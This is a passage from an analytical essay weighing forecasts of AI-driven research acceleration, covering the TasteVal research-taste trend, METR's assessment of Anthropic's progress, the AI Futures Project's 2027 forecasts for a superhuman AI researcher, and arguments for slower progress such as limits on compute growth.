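### What TasteVal changes

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement in place of that guess. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the leading models had doubled every 15.7 ECI points up to December 2025, and every 4.6 points after that. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling every 8 points or so. Using 4.6 instead changed the results over 10,000 simulations:

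| Result | Kokotajlo's assumption | TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It needs four assumptions:

- Each ECI point improves taste as much in a leading company's research as it does on TasteVal.
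- The trend since December 2025 continues throughout the forecast.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast.
- Kokotajlo's other settings from August 2026 are right.

The third is the assumption that skill at quick, scored tasks carries over to long-horizon judgement. If it is wrong, the result could reverse. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of skill at choosing problems and skill at choosing experiments, which weights the two equally. If models improved only at choosing experiments, overall taste would double every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo had assumed, so TasteVal would push the forecast back instead of bringing it forward. This is a real possibility, because models barely beat chance at picking the better research proposal in the TASTE benchmark.

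The second assumption is also doubtful because the faster trend may partly reflect models reaching the experts' level. The 95% interval for the new rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's figure.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the economists' model. One doubling every 4.6 points means that the same experiments become about 15% more useful with each point. The effect on total research effort depends on how the company spends its money:

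increase per point = (share spent on AI researchers × γ) + (share spent on experiments × 0.151)

γ measures how much more useful each AI researcher becomes when its ECI score rises by one point, and the economists put it between 0.15 and 0.3. "AI researchers" here means the compute for running them. The formula gives these increases, which have to exceed 0.154:

| Spending on people, experiments and AI researchers | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.225 | γ = 0.3 |
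|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.225 |
| 33%, 20%, 47% | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.140 |

In a fully automated company, almost any split of spending passes the threshold once γ is above about 0.21, which covers most of the economists' range. If a third of the money still goes to people, only values in the upper half of the range can pass, and none can once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A third is realistic, since an older estimate the economists cite put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models.

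This calculation also assumes that TasteVal's rate applies to large companies and that γ doesn't already include experimental taste. Its most important assumption is full automation. A company would stop paying people only if AI could choose research directions and decide which results to trust, so the favourable case assumes that agents already have good long-horizon judgement.

Even full automation might not reach the threshold if TasteVal's trend is at the slow end of its interval. With one doubling every 8.8 points, equal spending on experiments and AI researchers, and a γ of 0.225, the increase would be 0.152, just below the threshold.

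### What has sped up so far

Public evidence of acceleration varies widely between fields. In METR's August 2026 survey, for example, the number of vulnerabilities found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this hard to measure, and the survey came before the autumn's major proofs.

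The optimization problems showed no such rise. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, a 0.6% speed-up. One possible reason, according to METR, is that optimization is harder for AI than finding vulnerabilities. Some companies also limit how much their public models can help with AI research. Anthropic, for example, limited Fable 5's help with requests such as building pre-training systems.

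METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

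METR's main estimate, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

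METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But new methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

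A doubling of pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because the economists' model allows a similar speed-up at 0.09. It also doesn't show that agents have good long-horizon judgement. METR's measure covers well-specified tasks, and a company could improve its agents' performance on those through faster coding, better-run experiments and more training on tasks that a program can score. METR's estimate only measures recent progress, but using it to predict full automation requires assuming that these skills carry over to work that needs long-horizon judgement.

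### The forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow things down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

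| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

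The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on reports from AI companies' staff. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, which is the estimate with all developers included, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The February date has the weakest support. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which predicted the fastest progress, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept those and discarded the rest. If the model missed the speed-up because it leaves something out, the few simulations that matched may be no better than the others at predicting what comes next. They looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the model forecast slower progress.

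These forecasts assume that skill at quick tasks carries over to judgement. In the typical retained simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. TasteVal supports this for choosing experiments, at least on small problems, but there is no similar evidence for choosing research directions. Extrapolating from employees' estimates of how much AI helps them relies on a similar assumption, because the work AI already speeds up may be easier to automate than the rest.

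The group's forecasts have also changed direction several times. In December 2025, it put full automation of coding three to five years later than in its AI 2027 model, mainly because it had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to prefer estimates of how much AI helps programmers over METR's time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then, their dates had become only slightly earlier. The November forecast was much earlier, after a single new report. Updating on strong evidence is sensible, but such large swings suggest that the next report could also move the dates a long way.

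### Reasons to expect slower progress

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project have often expected slower change. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether growth in effective compute would triple during some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. These forecasts predate the acceleration at Anthropic, but even a doubling there would fall short of the tripling in the question.

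A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, which Cunningham and Shetty cite, also gives a later date, predicting 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. They group it with models in which AI speeds people up by taking over more and more of their tasks. Such a prediction assumes that the progress that automates the earlier tasks will eventually automate the last ones, which probably include the hardest judgements. Slower forecasts can therefore also assume that skills carry over to harder tasks, but that this takes longer.

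The strongest argument for slower progress is that much of the current pace comes from growth in training compute. By the economists' figures, training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Growth by a factor of 4.5 adds almost 10 ECI points a year, and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms adds about 7. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by nearly 60%. It would slow further if algorithmic progress also depends on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

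Growth in compute could slow because AI companies can't indefinitely increase their spending faster than the economy grows. Local opposition is already a problem too, since at least 20 data-center projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that the fast progress on long tasks will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while that spending is small. Even so, the essay's median forecast put artificial general intelligence only three years away.

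Limits on how many experiments can usefully run at once could also slow progress after AI has taken over research. Phil Trammell argues this in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding agents doesn't shorten the wait. Better judgement would reduce the number of experiments in the sequence, but a large training run would still take weeks or months.
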